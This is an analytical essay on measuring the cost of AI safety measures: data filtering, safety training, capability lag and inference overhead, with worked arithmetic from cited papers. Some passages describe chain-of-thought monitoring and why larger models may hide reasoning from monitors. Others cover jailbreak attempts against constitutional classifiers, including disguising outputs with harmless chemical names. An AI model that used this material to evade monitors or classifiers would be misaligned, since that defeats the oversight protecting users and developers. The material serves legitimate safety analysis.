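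*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tests whether a single non-zero weight can have its own explanation. It covers the 2025 coding model, a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70m, a small dense model used as a control. A substantial share of the non-zero weights in the sparse models passed the test, far more than in the dense models. This suggests that the sparse models are more interpretable than their small circuits alone indicate, but it doesn't reduce the 100-fold compute overhead, and all the models are tiny by current standards.

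### Filtered data, with benefit and cost in one unit

Data filtering has the most fully worked-out compute figure, which measures the benefit of filtering. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) wanted models that lack a dangerous subject but keep everything else. Their models were too small to have dangerous abilities, so they removed medicine as a stand-in and tried to preserve biology, the closest subject. They compared a model trained on unfiltered educational web text with models trained on three filtered versions. The first version dropped whole documents that a classifier judged medical. The second kept the medical tokens in the text but did not train the model to predict them, and the third replaced those tokens with a blank marker.

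To express the filters' effect in compute, they calculated a retained compute fraction, the share of a filtered model's training compute that an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss on medical text. They estimated it by interpolating linearly between the unfiltered models' results on logarithmic axes, and they call its reciprocal the compute slowdown. For their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was about 30 for document filtering and more than 7,000 for replacing tokens.

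The 7,000-fold figure for token filtering may be an extrapolation. The paper describes models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, each trained on an amount of data proportional to its size. Compute therefore grows with the square of size, and the largest model used roughly 890 times the compute of the smallest. An unfiltered model with a seven-thousandth of the largest model's compute would have about 22 million parameters. Unless the baseline curve also included the 13-million-parameter model in the paper's table of architectures, the figure comes from extending that curve past its smallest model. The document-filtering figure falls within the range, because a thirtieth of the compute corresponds to a model of about 330 million parameters. Token filtering still removed far more capability than document filtering, but the exact number is less reliable.

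The factor of 7,000 measures how far the filtered model falls behind on medicine, not how much extra training an attacker who holds the model's weights would need to undo the filter. To measure the latter, Rathi and Radford trained the filtered models further on medical papers until they predicted medical text as well as the unfiltered baseline. For the largest models, this took 13 times as many tokens with token replacement as with RMU, a method that tries to scramble a model's knowledge of a topic after training.

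The tax is the capability lost in everything the developer wanted to keep, and the evidence on it is thinner. On multiple-choice tests, the token-filtered models scored slightly lower than the baseline in biology and about the same in other sciences and non-scientific subjects. They did very slightly worse on general instructions, in a comparison based on a single training run. These results are only weak reassurance, because multiple-choice scores are a coarse measure of the tax. A 1 percent rise in loss, equivalent to about 18 percent of the compute on the illustrative curve, could easily fail to show up in a test score.

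Rathi and Radford plot the losses on biology and on general text against compute, so the same calculation could measure the filter's effect on the kept subjects. If the retained fraction on biology were 0.85, the developer would give up the equivalent of 15 percent of its compute on biology in exchange for a slowdown in the thousands on medicine. It could compare the two directly, which it can't do with a refusal rate and a mathematics score. This is the best argument I know for measuring the effects of filters in compute, and it makes the headline figure's emphasis on medicine a little unfortunate.

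The filter itself takes additional compute. Rathi and Radford say that running their token classifier takes a small fraction of pretraining compute. The classifier has 224 million parameters, and they trained it on four times the usual amount of data for its size. By the common approximation that running a model over a text takes a third of the operations of training on it, labelling the corpus for the 1.8-billion-parameter model takes about 4 percent of that model's training compute. Training the classifier takes about 6 percent more. Both shares double if the 224 million counts only one of the classifier's two halves, which read the text in opposite directions. The filter therefore takes roughly 10 to 20 percent of this model's training compute. With the same classifier and a model ten times larger, the total falls below 1 percent, because the classifier is trained only once and the compute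 needed to run it grows more slowly than the compute for the main run.

A bigger model may need a better classifier. Rathi and Radford drew their training labels from models much more capable than the ones they were filtering for, and they point out that such a gap becomes harder to find as models grow. They also found that small increases in the label error rate made the filter much less effective. A developer can compensate by setting the classifier to remove more text than necessary and then training a larger model, which learns the kept subjects from what remains. This makes filtering require more training compute, since stricter filters raised the loss on the kept subjects as well as the removed ones, and only scale brought it back down.

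Selective gradient masking is an alternative to filtering that leaves the data in place. It steers what a model learns about a chosen subject into designated parameters, so that a developer can remove that knowledge afterwards. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports a better trade-off than filtering between what the model forgets and what it keeps, in one test with two languages and another that removed biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. Wrong labels also affect masking less than filtering. The paper's conclusion recommends masking where the safety benefit can justify "a certain penalty on compute efficiency", but doesn't quantify that penalty. Without a figure, a developer can't tell whether masking would still give the better trade-off if both methods had the same compute budget and filtering's leftover compute went into a larger model.

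### From benchmark points to compute in safety training

Sun and colleagues report the score on each test and an average gain over all of them, but the average can hide the alignment tax. On Llama3.1-8B, ordinary safety training cut the score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, from 67.3 to 57.1, and the score on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, from 1.9 to 0.7. The average gain for the same training was still 20 percent, largely because one safety score more than tripled. Sun and colleagues advise reading the individual results alongside the average.

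The reasoning models in *Safety Tax*, by Huang and colleagues, all have about 32 billion parameters, so their results provide no scaling curve. I also know of no published curve of scores against training compute that would convert the lost points into compute. Askell and colleagues tested several model sizes, but their largest models improved with the safety prompt, which would give a retained fraction above 1.

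Sun and colleagues come closest, because they ran the same tests on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Their tables give sizes and not training compute, so any conversion rests on a guess about the data. If every size saw the same amount of text, compute is proportional to size. If the amount of text grew with the model, compute is proportional to the square of size. The safety training in question used 10,000 examples. On IFEval, the 7-billion model scored 64.33 before it and 57.30 after it, and the 3-billion model scored 54.71. The safety training thus cost 7.03 of the 9.62 points that separate the two sizes, and the retained fraction under the first guess is

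(3/7)^(7.03/9.62) ≈ 0.54.

The same calculation for the other tests gives the table below. HHH measures whether a model prefers helpful, honest and harmless answers.

| Test | 0.5B | 3B | 7B | 7B after safety training | Retained fraction, equal data | Retained fraction, data grows with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHH | 65.75 | 80.46 | 88.77 | 88.34 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| MMLU | 37.14 | 65.36 | 73.50 | 72.00 | 0.86 | 0.73 |
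| IFEval | 22.55 | 54.71 | 64.33 | 57.30 | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| SimpleQA | 0.69 | 1.48 | 3.33 | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.008 |

One run of safety training on one model was therefore equivalent to losing between 4 percent and more than 99 percent of the training compute. The SimpleQA row is the least reliable, because its scores are all close to zero and a few dozen questions could move them. Even without it, the tax under the first guess runs from 4 to 46 percent. The models on the curve had also already been through their developer's post-training, so the slope between sizes reflects more than pretraining. I would not quote any single cell as the compute equivalent of safety training. The rows do show that a 1.5-point loss on MMLU is more serious than it looks, because a model more than twice the size gains only 8 points.

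The amount of safety gained matters here too. With DPO, a method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers, the same model lost less of its compute than with the ordinary training, but it also gained less safety. Under the first guess, it kept 0.99 of its compute on MMLU and 0.91 on IFEval. Its score on StrongReject, a test of resisting harmful requests, rose from 44.8 to 63.6, against 90.5 with the ordinary training.

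Pricing safety training in pretraining compute can also greatly overstate the compute needed to recover the lost capability. Sun and colleagues propose removing from each safety update the part that would worsen the model's results on a small sample of general tasks. With this method, Qwen2.5-7B scored 63.03 on IFEval and 3.61 on SimpleQA, recovering nearly all of its losses. The retained fraction on IFEval rose from 0.54 to 0.89, a gain equivalent to about 1.7 times the pretraining compute. The method lengthened safety training by 67 minutes, from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes, and raised the number of tokens processed from 3.97 million to 4.39 million. By comparison, pretraining would have used 140 billion tokens at only 20 tokens per parameter.

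Some of that recovery came at the expense of safety. The StrongReject score fell from 90.5 to 87.4, and the score on WildChat, another safety test, fell from 64.2 to 57.6. Replay, which mixes in general training data, recovered less and reduced safety more. It took 4 hours 5 minutes, left IFEval at 53.4, below the untreated version, and cut StrongReject to 70.4. Still, a developer who has lost 7 points on IFEval this way can regain them without training a model with nearly twice the compute. The pretraining equivalent measures how much ability was lost. When safety training has disturbed an ability that the model still largely has, restoring it can take thousands of times less compute than that equivalent.

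## Months of lag behind the frontier

An alignment tax stated in months includes the time needed to satisfy a safety constraint, which a compute figure doesn't show. Sun and colleagues restored most of a model's lost ability to follow instructions with about an hour of extra training, but other safety work takes months, and having plenty of chips may not shorten it. A developer can also compare a tax in months directly with the gap between itself and its nearest rival.

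### The case for time

Safety work is often serial, meaning that one step can't start until another has finished. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* lists the steps OpenAI and its competitors took to align a language model. They collected prompts and example answers, trained the model on them, collected people's comparisons of its answers, trained a second model to predict those preferences, used that model as the reward in further training, and then had people evaluate the result. Most steps needed some debugging and repetition. OpenAI cut the sequence from about nine months to three by reusing data and code, but extra chips would have sped up only the training. Suppose that half of a nine-month sequence is computation and the other half is waiting on people. Doubling the chips would cut the total to 6.75 months, and no number of chips would cut it below 4.5.

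Yudkowsky (2017), in *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, estimated the size of the delay. He compared two projects with the same ideas about AI capabilities and similar computing resources. One hurries where it can but stays careful enough to keep its chance of success above 25 percent, while the other cuts every corner. He expected the careful project to need at least 50 percent more serial time or two more years, whichever is less. If the less careful project took two years, the careful one would therefore need at least three, and if it took six, the careful one would need at least eight.

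His reasons come from ordinary engineering. The careful team must build extra monitoring parts, test for longer and get changes approved by more people. If a person must approve each of the system's major actions, the system can work no faster than that person can approve them. He points to space probes, secure operating systems and hospital equipment as products for which strict requirements add at least 50 percent to development. Some of these comparisons are about money rather than time. By his account, some of NASA's nearly bug-free code cost 100 times as much per line, but that doesn't show how much later it was ready. The 50 percent figure is a sensible default for a project manager, but no measurement of an AI project supports it.

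Time can also be the limiting constraint when compute is not. Leike thinks a tenfold or even hundredfold performance tax could be acceptable in some cases for AI systems that do alignment research, because they don't compete for customers. Delay would still matter, because if alignment research fell behind the growth of capabilities, developers would have to slow down or pause, which he expects to be very hard to coordinate.

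A developer can treat its lead over rivals as a budget for safety. Suppose it is eight months ahead. A constraint leaves its new model only as capable as its unconstrained models would have been two months earlier, and safety testing delays the release by another three months. Together these use five months of the lead, leaving three. Hubinger's training competitiveness rests on the same idea. The delay also costs revenue, but a developer mainly worried about who builds the most capable system first would measure the tax in months.

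### Reading a lag off a chart

Capability lag is the time between a constrained model's release and the earlier date when some model first scored at least as high. On a plot of the best score of any model against date, the lag is the horizontal distance from the constrained model's point back to the line. The line is a staircase, because the best score changes only when someone releases a better model.

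*How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), a personal web page, applies this to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. For a model that comes out on date D with score S,

gap = D − T,

where T is the earliest date on which a closed model scored at least S. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, scored 51 on an index compiled by Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model scored 60 by then, so GLM-5.2 was 9 points behind vertically and 3.4 months behind horizontally.

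The 3.4-month lag is the time since the frontier stood at 51. It doesn't predict how long GLM-5.2's developer will need to reach 60. If the frontier has just jumped, catching up may take much longer than the lag.

The chart also needs a score that stays informative for years. Most benchmarks saturate within a few years, or even months. After that, the staircase is flat and every good model appears to have the same date.

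### One scale for many benchmarks

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with saturation by fitting a single scale to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Their statistical model predicts the score of model m on benchmark b as

score(m, b) = σ(α_b · (C_m − D_b)), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

C_m is the model's capability and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, both in the same units. If they are equal, the predicted score is 50 percent. The slope α_b sets how fast the score rises as capability passes difficulty. The sigmoid σ flattens out near 0 and 100 percent, as scores do when a benchmark is much too hard or much too easy.

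The fit can put different benchmarks on one scale because some models took several of them. If the models that score 95 percent on one benchmark score 10 percent on another, the fit gives the second a higher difficulty. It can then compare two models that never took the same test. The scale is arbitrary, because adding a constant to every capability and difficulty changes no prediction. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1.

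The fit uses neither release dates nor training compute, so it doesn't force capability to rise steadily with time. Even so, frontier capability rose by about 0.55 units a year (95 percent confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. A constraint that lowers a model's capability by 0.1 units therefore puts it 0.1/0.55 of a year, or 2.2 months, further behind the frontier, with a range of 1.8 to 2.7 months across the confidence interval.

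On the same scale, the ten most capable models, from developers including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, were within about 0.2 units of one another, or about 4.4 months of progress. A constraint that lowered a model's capability by 0.1 units would erase half of a 0.2-unit lead.

Epoch AI keeps an updated version of the scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the index uses the same sigmoid and sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Every other model has a 90 percent credible interval. Only differences between models' scores are meaningful, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*. When the index began, 5 points roughly equalled a doubling of the time horizon measured by the research organisation METR. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system can complete at a set success rate.

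### From lost points to months

Epoch AI found that the frontier has gained 14 ECI points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 it rose from 150.0 to 162.5, which is close to 15 points a year. With g for the yearly gain,

lag in months = 12 · (points lost)/g.

At 15 points a year, a constraint that costs 4 index points sets a model back 3.2 months.

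A loss on one benchmark has to be converted into index points first. Epoch's fit gives two benchmarks the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08. A model with an ECI of 150 should score 72 percent on the first and 59 percent on the second. Suppose a safety constraint takes 10 percentage points off each score. Solving the sigmoid for capability gives

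points lost = [ln(s/(1 − s)) − ln(s′/(1 − s′))]/α,

where s is the score before the constraint and s′ is the score after it. On ARC-AGI, the fall from 72 to 62 percent comes to (0.944 − 0.490)/0.21, about 2.2 index points, or 1.7 months. On WeirdML, the fall from 59 to 49 percent comes to about 5 index points, or 4 months. The same 10 points cost more than twice as much time on the benchmark with the shallower slope.

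The frontier advances in jumps, so dividing a score loss by a yearly rate, which assumes steady progress, can give a very inaccurate lag when the loss is small. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.48 when it came out on 9 June 2026. The table below shows hypothetical cases in which a constraint had lowered that score by various amounts.

| Index points lost | First frontier model at or above the lowered score | Lag read off the staircase | Lag at 15 points a year |
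|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-5.5 Pro, April 2026 | 1.5 months | 0.8 months |
| 3 | GPT-5.5 Pro, April 2026 | 1.5 months | 2.4 months |
| 4 | GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | 3.2 months | 3.2 months |
| 6 | GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | 3.2 months | 4.8 months |
| 8 | GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 | 5.9 months | 6.4 months |

Losses of 1 point and 3 points have the same lag on the staircase because no frontier model scored between those two levels. The yearly rate is a better measure of a small tax, while the staircase shows which rivals the constrained model would have fallen behind.

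Neither method is precise enough to measure a small tax on a single model. The 90 percent interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, which spans more than 5 months of progress. A developer can get a more precise estimate by running the constrained and unconstrained versions on the same benchmarks, since much of the uncertainty about the benchmarks' difficulty would then affect both versions equally.

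### The lag of open-weight models

Researchers have repeatedly measured how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier. This lag isn't an alignment tax, because publishing a model's weights isn't a safety constraint, but the results show how much a measured lag depends on the rules for calculating it.

Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged the frontier by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the frontier model was not significantly better. It resampled the benchmark scores many times, refitted the index each time, and counted the open model as having caught up with an older frontier model if it beat that model in at least 5 percent of the refits. Epoch AI's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

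Counting an open model as caught up when it has a 5 percent chance of being better is generous. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher estimated score, the average lag rose to six months. The gap in scores was 8 points, or almost seven months of progress at 14 points a year. The stricter rule is safer for pricing a constraint, because under the lenient one a real loss counts as zero whenever the data are too noisy to prove it.

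Epoch gives two reasons why even these figures may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse than closed models on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers optimise harder for public tests. Developers of closed models also don't always release their best ones, so the best released models may be behind the real frontier.

The lag of open-weight models doesn't measure the effect of openness, because much of it may reflect smaller training budgets. Epoch estimates that Moonshot, a Chinese company, trained the open-weight Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Its estimate for GPT-5, which it labels speculative, is 6.6 × 10^25, about 11 times as much. To isolate the lag caused by a safety constraint, a developer has to compare two of its own models trained with the same budget, one with the constraint and one without, and then convert the difference in capability into months using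 the dates when frontier models reached each level.

The lag also varies by skill. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares how well open and closed models carry out cyberattacks. It uses 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a vulnerability, and simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. The attack on one network has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. The estimates for GLM-5.2 show how widely measures of lag can differ. The last row of the table comes from applying the staircase method to Epoch's published scores.

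| Test | Closed model used for comparison | Lag of GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| AISI, narrow cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated network attack | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Gemini 3 Pro | 6.9 months |

DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, was five months behind on the narrow tasks. On the long attack it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the cyber frontier. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence, because it has fewer networks than tasks and can't tell whether a model stalled for lack of hacking skill or persistence over a long job. Still, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page that collects its work on the subject, also lists a lag of six to seven months for cyber skills in October 2026. The lag was about seven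 months for reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

A single lag figure can therefore miss a constraint that affects only one skill. Rathi and Radford's token filter left a model far behind in medicine and nearly level elsewhere, so its lag on a general index would be close to zero. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number can't fully describe a model. Their fit underestimated Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a coding benchmark and overestimated several Claude models on a test that combines images and text. For benchmarks with more than 25 scores, it explained about 71 percent of the variation on average. That is good for comparing general ability, but models can still differ greatly on particular skills.

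AISI also shows why someone other than the developer might want the tax stated in months. It calls the lag preparation time, during which defenders can use the best closed systems before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. Defenders need time to repair their systems, so a window stated in FLOP would be of little use to them. AISI measured a lag of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025 and four to seven months in 2026. It doesn't claim that the next open models will catch up as quickly, because two closed models made unusually large jumps in April 2026.

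### A constraint priced in years

Google measured the effect of a training constraint directly as lag by comparing the usefulness of its language model VaultGemma (2025) with that of non-private models from several years earlier. It trained VaultGemma with differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that no single training example has more than a small influence on the finished model. Developers usually achieve this by limiting each example's effect on the training updates and adding random noise.

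Anyone who remembers those older models can understand this lag, whereas a compute multiplier would mean little to most readers. The lag is also large. Three years before Claude Fable 5, the best model on Epoch's index was GPT-4, which scored 36 points lower, so a frontier developer that accepted a three-year lag in June 2026 would have been selling the equivalent of GPT-4.

The comparison with older models should also account for how much compute each model used. Frontier training runs have grown quickly, so a private model trained with a modern budget might only match an old model that used a small fraction of that compute. The difference in dates would then understate the loss from private training. If the two models used similar compute, the lag mostly reflects that loss, including the lost benefit of several years of better algorithms. We also can't assume that larger models would have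 the same lag in years as VaultGemma, because extra compute may or may not reduce the effect of the noise.

### When progress changes speed

The main objection to measuring the tax in months is that the capability gained in a month varies. Ho and colleagues found a break in the frontier's trend in April 2024. Capability rose by 0.352 units a year before the break and 0.689 after it, so a loss of 0.2 units equaled a lag of 6.8 months at the earlier pace and 3.5 months at the later one. A developer could therefore report that it had halved its tax when its capability loss hadn't changed. The break is uncertain, since the same procedure found accelerations in an average of 38 percent of simulated histories that had none. But Epoch also found that non-reasoning models gained 6 index points a year, less than half the frontier's rate after reasoning models arrived.

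The difference in pace matters most when a constraint prevents a developer from using a new method. Suppose a safety rule banned long chains of reasoning, and the developer's models kept improving at 6 points a year while the frontier gained 14. In a year, the constrained models would make only as much progress as the frontier makes in about five months, so the lag would grow by roughly seven months every year. A lag measured at the first release would therefore badly understate the tax at the third release.

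Defenders of measuring in months can reply that developers compete over calendar time. A developer deciding whether to spend three months on testing needs to know who could overtake it in that time, and it can judge that from its lead without knowing how many index points a month is worth. This reply is strongest for serial work. If outside experts need three months to examine a model, the delay is three months at any pace of progress, while the capability forgone rises from 1.5 index points at 6 points a year to 3.5 at 14. The objection to months is stronger for a constraint that removes a fixed amount of capability, because the points stay the same while the equivalent number of months changes with the pace.

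Using a shared calendar also assumes that progress speeds up for everyone at once. If the leading developer's own AI systems accelerate its research, it loses more capability from a three-month pause than a rival without such systems would. Its lead in months might still look unchanged while the capability gap grew, because the rival's models would continue to match what the leader had at some earlier date.

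## Inference overhead

Inference overhead measures the recurring cost of running a safety measure. For example, a screening classifier added to a finished model adds almost no training compute or capability lag, but the company pays to run it every time someone sends a message.

### The case for counting compute at the point of use

Customers feel inference overhead more directly than extra training compute. If every answer takes 20 percent more compute, the company has to charge more, earn less, limit usage or make people wait. The company pays for a training run once and can spread the cost over everything it later sells. Inference compute is also easy to convert into money, because cloud providers rent chips by the hour and developers sell model access by the token. Leike prefers inference overhead as a unit for this reason in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*.

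A developer can also measure inference overhead on systems it already has, whereas the compute-equivalent method usually depends on a guess about a model that nobody has trained. The developer runs the baseline on a set of tasks, gives the constrained system more compute until it reaches the same score, and compares how much compute each used. It can repeat the measurement on its own traffic whenever the model or the constraint changes.

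The total cost of a given percentage overhead depends on how much the system will run. Leike imagines AI systems doing alignment research that would take 1 percent of the cost of developing a new model. A 1,000 percent tax on that work would raise it to 11 percent, which a developer might well accept. The same tax on a chatbot with millions of users would multiply its running costs by 11. Leike adds that the tax must not be much higher for the next generation of models, because the taxes would then compound.

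### Leike's measure and its arithmetic

Suppose alignment lowers a model's performance on some ability. If the aligned model needs T percent more inference compute to recover its original performance, Leike says it has a T percent alignment tax. His examples use best-of-n sampling, in which the model answers the same question n times and a selection step keeps the best answer. A model that always needs best-of-2 has a tax of 100 percent. For a model that needs best-of-4 on a tenth of its tasks, he calculates 4 × 10% = 40%.

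The two examples follow different conventions. Best-of-2 takes two answers where the baseline takes one, and Leike counts only the additional answer. Best-of-4 takes three additional answers, so on a tenth of tasks the tax is 3 × 10% = 30%. If a share f of tasks needs best-of-n, the formula is

T = f · (n − 1) · 100%.

Counting all n answers overstates the tax by a factor of n/(n − 1), which is 4/3 for best-of-4 and 2 for best-of-2. The 40 percent figure would be correct for a developer who answers every question once, discards the bad answers and draws four new ones to replace each.

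Neither figure includes the selection step. Davidson and colleagues estimate that writing 100 solutions and having a verifier pick from them takes 200 times the original inference compute, twice as much as writing the solutions alone. At that ratio, best-of-2 would take four units of compute, a 300 percent tax.

A simple model shows how many answers a given loss requires. Let q be the baseline's chance of answering correctly and p the constrained model's. If the attempts are independent and the selection step always spots a correct answer, n attempts succeed with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to q gives

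n = ln(1 − q)/ln(1 − p).

In Huang and colleagues' *Safety Tax* experiment, SafeChain lowered average accuracy from 63.4 to 56.3 percent. The formula gives n ≈ 1.21, a tax of about 21 percent. DirectRefusal lowered accuracy to 32.5 percent, which gives n ≈ 2.56, a tax of about 156 percent. Both taxes are lower bounds, because the calculation assumes that all questions are equally hard and that selection is perfect and takes no compute. On real tests, a model's failures cluster on questions that are hard for it, where a second attempt helps less.

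### Paying for reasoning that a monitor can follow

Developers can also use more inference compute by letting a model reason for longer. A second model, the monitor, can then read the chain of thought for signs of misbehaviour, such as cheating on a task. OpenAI calls a system monitorable to the extent that a monitor can predict such properties of its behaviour. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) measures how much extra inference compute it takes to make a system easier to monitor.

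Researchers trained a series of models with pretraining compute that varied by a factor of about 100, then trained each with the same reinforcement learning on mathematics, science and coding tasks. They ran every model at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how long it thinks. They measured capability as the average pass rate on three tests (GPQA-Diamond, AIME 2025 and CodeForces) and monitorability with a suite of 13 evaluations. They interpolated between effort levels to compare models of different sizes at the same capability.

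A smaller model run at higher effort reached capability comparable to that of a large model run at low effort and was easier to monitor, but it used more inference compute. A plausible reason it was easier to monitor is that a larger model does more computation per token, so more of its reasoning can happen without appearing in the text. The smaller model produces a longer and more informative text for the monitor, and monitorability generally improved as models reasoned for longer.

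Running a model takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token. A hypothetical model with 400 billion parameters would therefore use about 8 × 10^14 operations to write 1,000 tokens. If a model with 100 billion parameters needed 8,000 tokens to do equally well, it would use 1.6 × 10^15 operations, an overhead of 100 percent. OpenAI marks its own multipliers on a chart but gives no figure for them in the accompanying text.

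OpenAI uses "monitorability tax" for both this extra inference compute at comparable capability and the loss of capability at equal inference compute. A developer that has decided to use more compute could let the large model think for longer, or switch to the smaller model and let it think for much longer. At equal compute, the smaller model is slightly less capable and far easier to monitor. The loss of capability is the better measure if the developer would have used the extra compute anyway, because the best alternative, ignoring monitorability, is then the large model at higher effort.

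The size of the trade-off is uncertain. OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one deviated noticeably from the monitorability trend, possibly by chance. The capability tests also resembled the training tasks, so the smaller model might fall further behind on unfamiliar tasks.

OpenAI has since revised part of the monitorability measurement. Some evaluations change the model's task, for example by adding a hint, and run the model 30 times with the change and 30 times without it. The 2025 analysis kept every case in which the behaviour of interest became more frequent, even by chance. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses some of the runs to decide whether an effect is real and the rest to measure it. In one evaluation, an apparent fall in monitorability late in training turned out to be noise. The comparison of model sizes used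 the older rule, so the monitorability gained from extra compute is less certain than the amount of compute required.

Inference overhead should also include the monitor's own compute. OpenAI found that larger monitors and monitors with higher reasoning effort generally predict behaviour better, so a developer can add compute to the model, the monitor or both. In preliminary tests, OpenAI also asked models follow-up questions, and the reasoning behind the replies gave the monitor more information. A developer could save compute by asking follow-up questions only about answers that need closer checking.

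### How a classifier's overhead fell within a year

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are the best-documented case of a deployed safeguard with a measured overhead. These small models screen conversations for dangerous content. Anthropic trains them on synthetic examples that a language model writes from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden topics. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a system with one classifier for users' messages and another for the model's answers. A version guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet against chemical weapons requests cut the success rate of a set of automated attacks from 86 percent to under 5 percent, with an inference overhead of 23.7 percent.

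That figure is a ratio of prices. Sharma and colleagues sampled 1,000 exchanges from Claude.ai, in which the average input had about 19,323 tokens and the average answer had 607. The input classifier reads the whole input and generates one token, and the output classifier reads the answer and generates none. They multiplied these counts by Anthropic's list prices. Sonnet costs $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, so an average exchange costs 6.71 cents. Both classifiers run on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model that costs $0.80 per million input tokens, so screening costs 1.59 cents. The ratio is 23.7%, which matches the published overhead. List prices include a profit margin, so this ratio equals the ratio of compute costs only if the margin is the same on both models.

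The overhead also depends on the traffic. At the same prices, an exchange with 1,000 tokens in and 1,000 out would have an overhead of about 9 percent, because generating Sonnet's answers costs far more than running the classifiers on them. The choice of classifier affects the overhead more. Sharma and colleagues also tested Sonnet itself as the classifier, with a prompt and no special training, which would add roughly 89 percent to the cost of their average exchange.

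*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared four systems. The earlier design was vulnerable to attackers who told the model to disguise its answer, for example by giving chemicals harmless names, because the output classifier did not read the instruction. An "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it, was more robust but used 50 percent more compute. The later systems reduced the compute needed.

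| System | Compute (previous generation = 100) | Attack attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Refusals on production traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Production system | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The cascade saves compute by running the large classifier only on suspicious exchanges. A small classifier, which uses about a third as much compute, screens every exchange and passes on about a tenth of them. If the large classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the cascade uses about 1/3 + 1/10 = 0.43 units. Newer models and a more efficient pipeline account for much of the remaining saving.

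The production system replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, a simple formula that scores the activations the guarded model has already computed while writing its answer. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that such a probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, against about 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier. The probe adds so little compute that almost all the overhead comes from the 5.5 percent of traffic sent on to the large classifier. That overhead is 0.055 units per exchange, about an eighth of the cascade's, as in the table.

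Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the final overhead at roughly 1 percent of compute if the system guarded Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. This fits the table, since 3.5 percent of 23.7 percent is 0.8 percent. But the two headline figures describe different guarded models, and the same classifier adds a smaller percentage to a model that uses more compute. The fall from 100 to 3.5 in the table, a factor of about 29, is the safer measure of progress.

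The system with lower overhead also has to be at least as safe, and the evidence for that is good but limited. At the previous generation's rate of discovery, 198,000 attempts would have turned up between three and four high-risk vulnerabilities on average. Even with no improvement, attackers would find one or none about 12 percent of the time by chance. The attackers' questions and rewards also changed. However, in an estimated 1,736 hours of trying, they found no universal jailbreak against the production system, meaning a single method that extracts detailed answers to all the forbidden questions.

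### Delay, refusals and one-off costs

The same compute overhead can add very different amounts of waiting time. A developer can generate two answers in parallel, so best-of-2 adds 100 percent to the compute and almost nothing to the time needed to finish. However, the user can't watch the answer appear word by word, because nothing can be sent until one answer has been selected. Longer reasoning takes more time because the model must generate its tokens one after another. In the invented example above, the smaller model writes eight times as many tokens, so even if it writes each one four times as fast, the user waits twice as long. OpenAI left wall-clock time out of its analysis, though it notes that this time may matter in some deployment decisions.

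Sharma and colleagues required low latency and word-by-word delivery from the start. Their output classifier scores the answer at every token and can stop it partway. They rejected a more accurate design because theirs made word-by-word delivery simpler. They therefore gave up some screening accuracy to keep users from waiting, and the 23.7 percent overhead does not include that loss.

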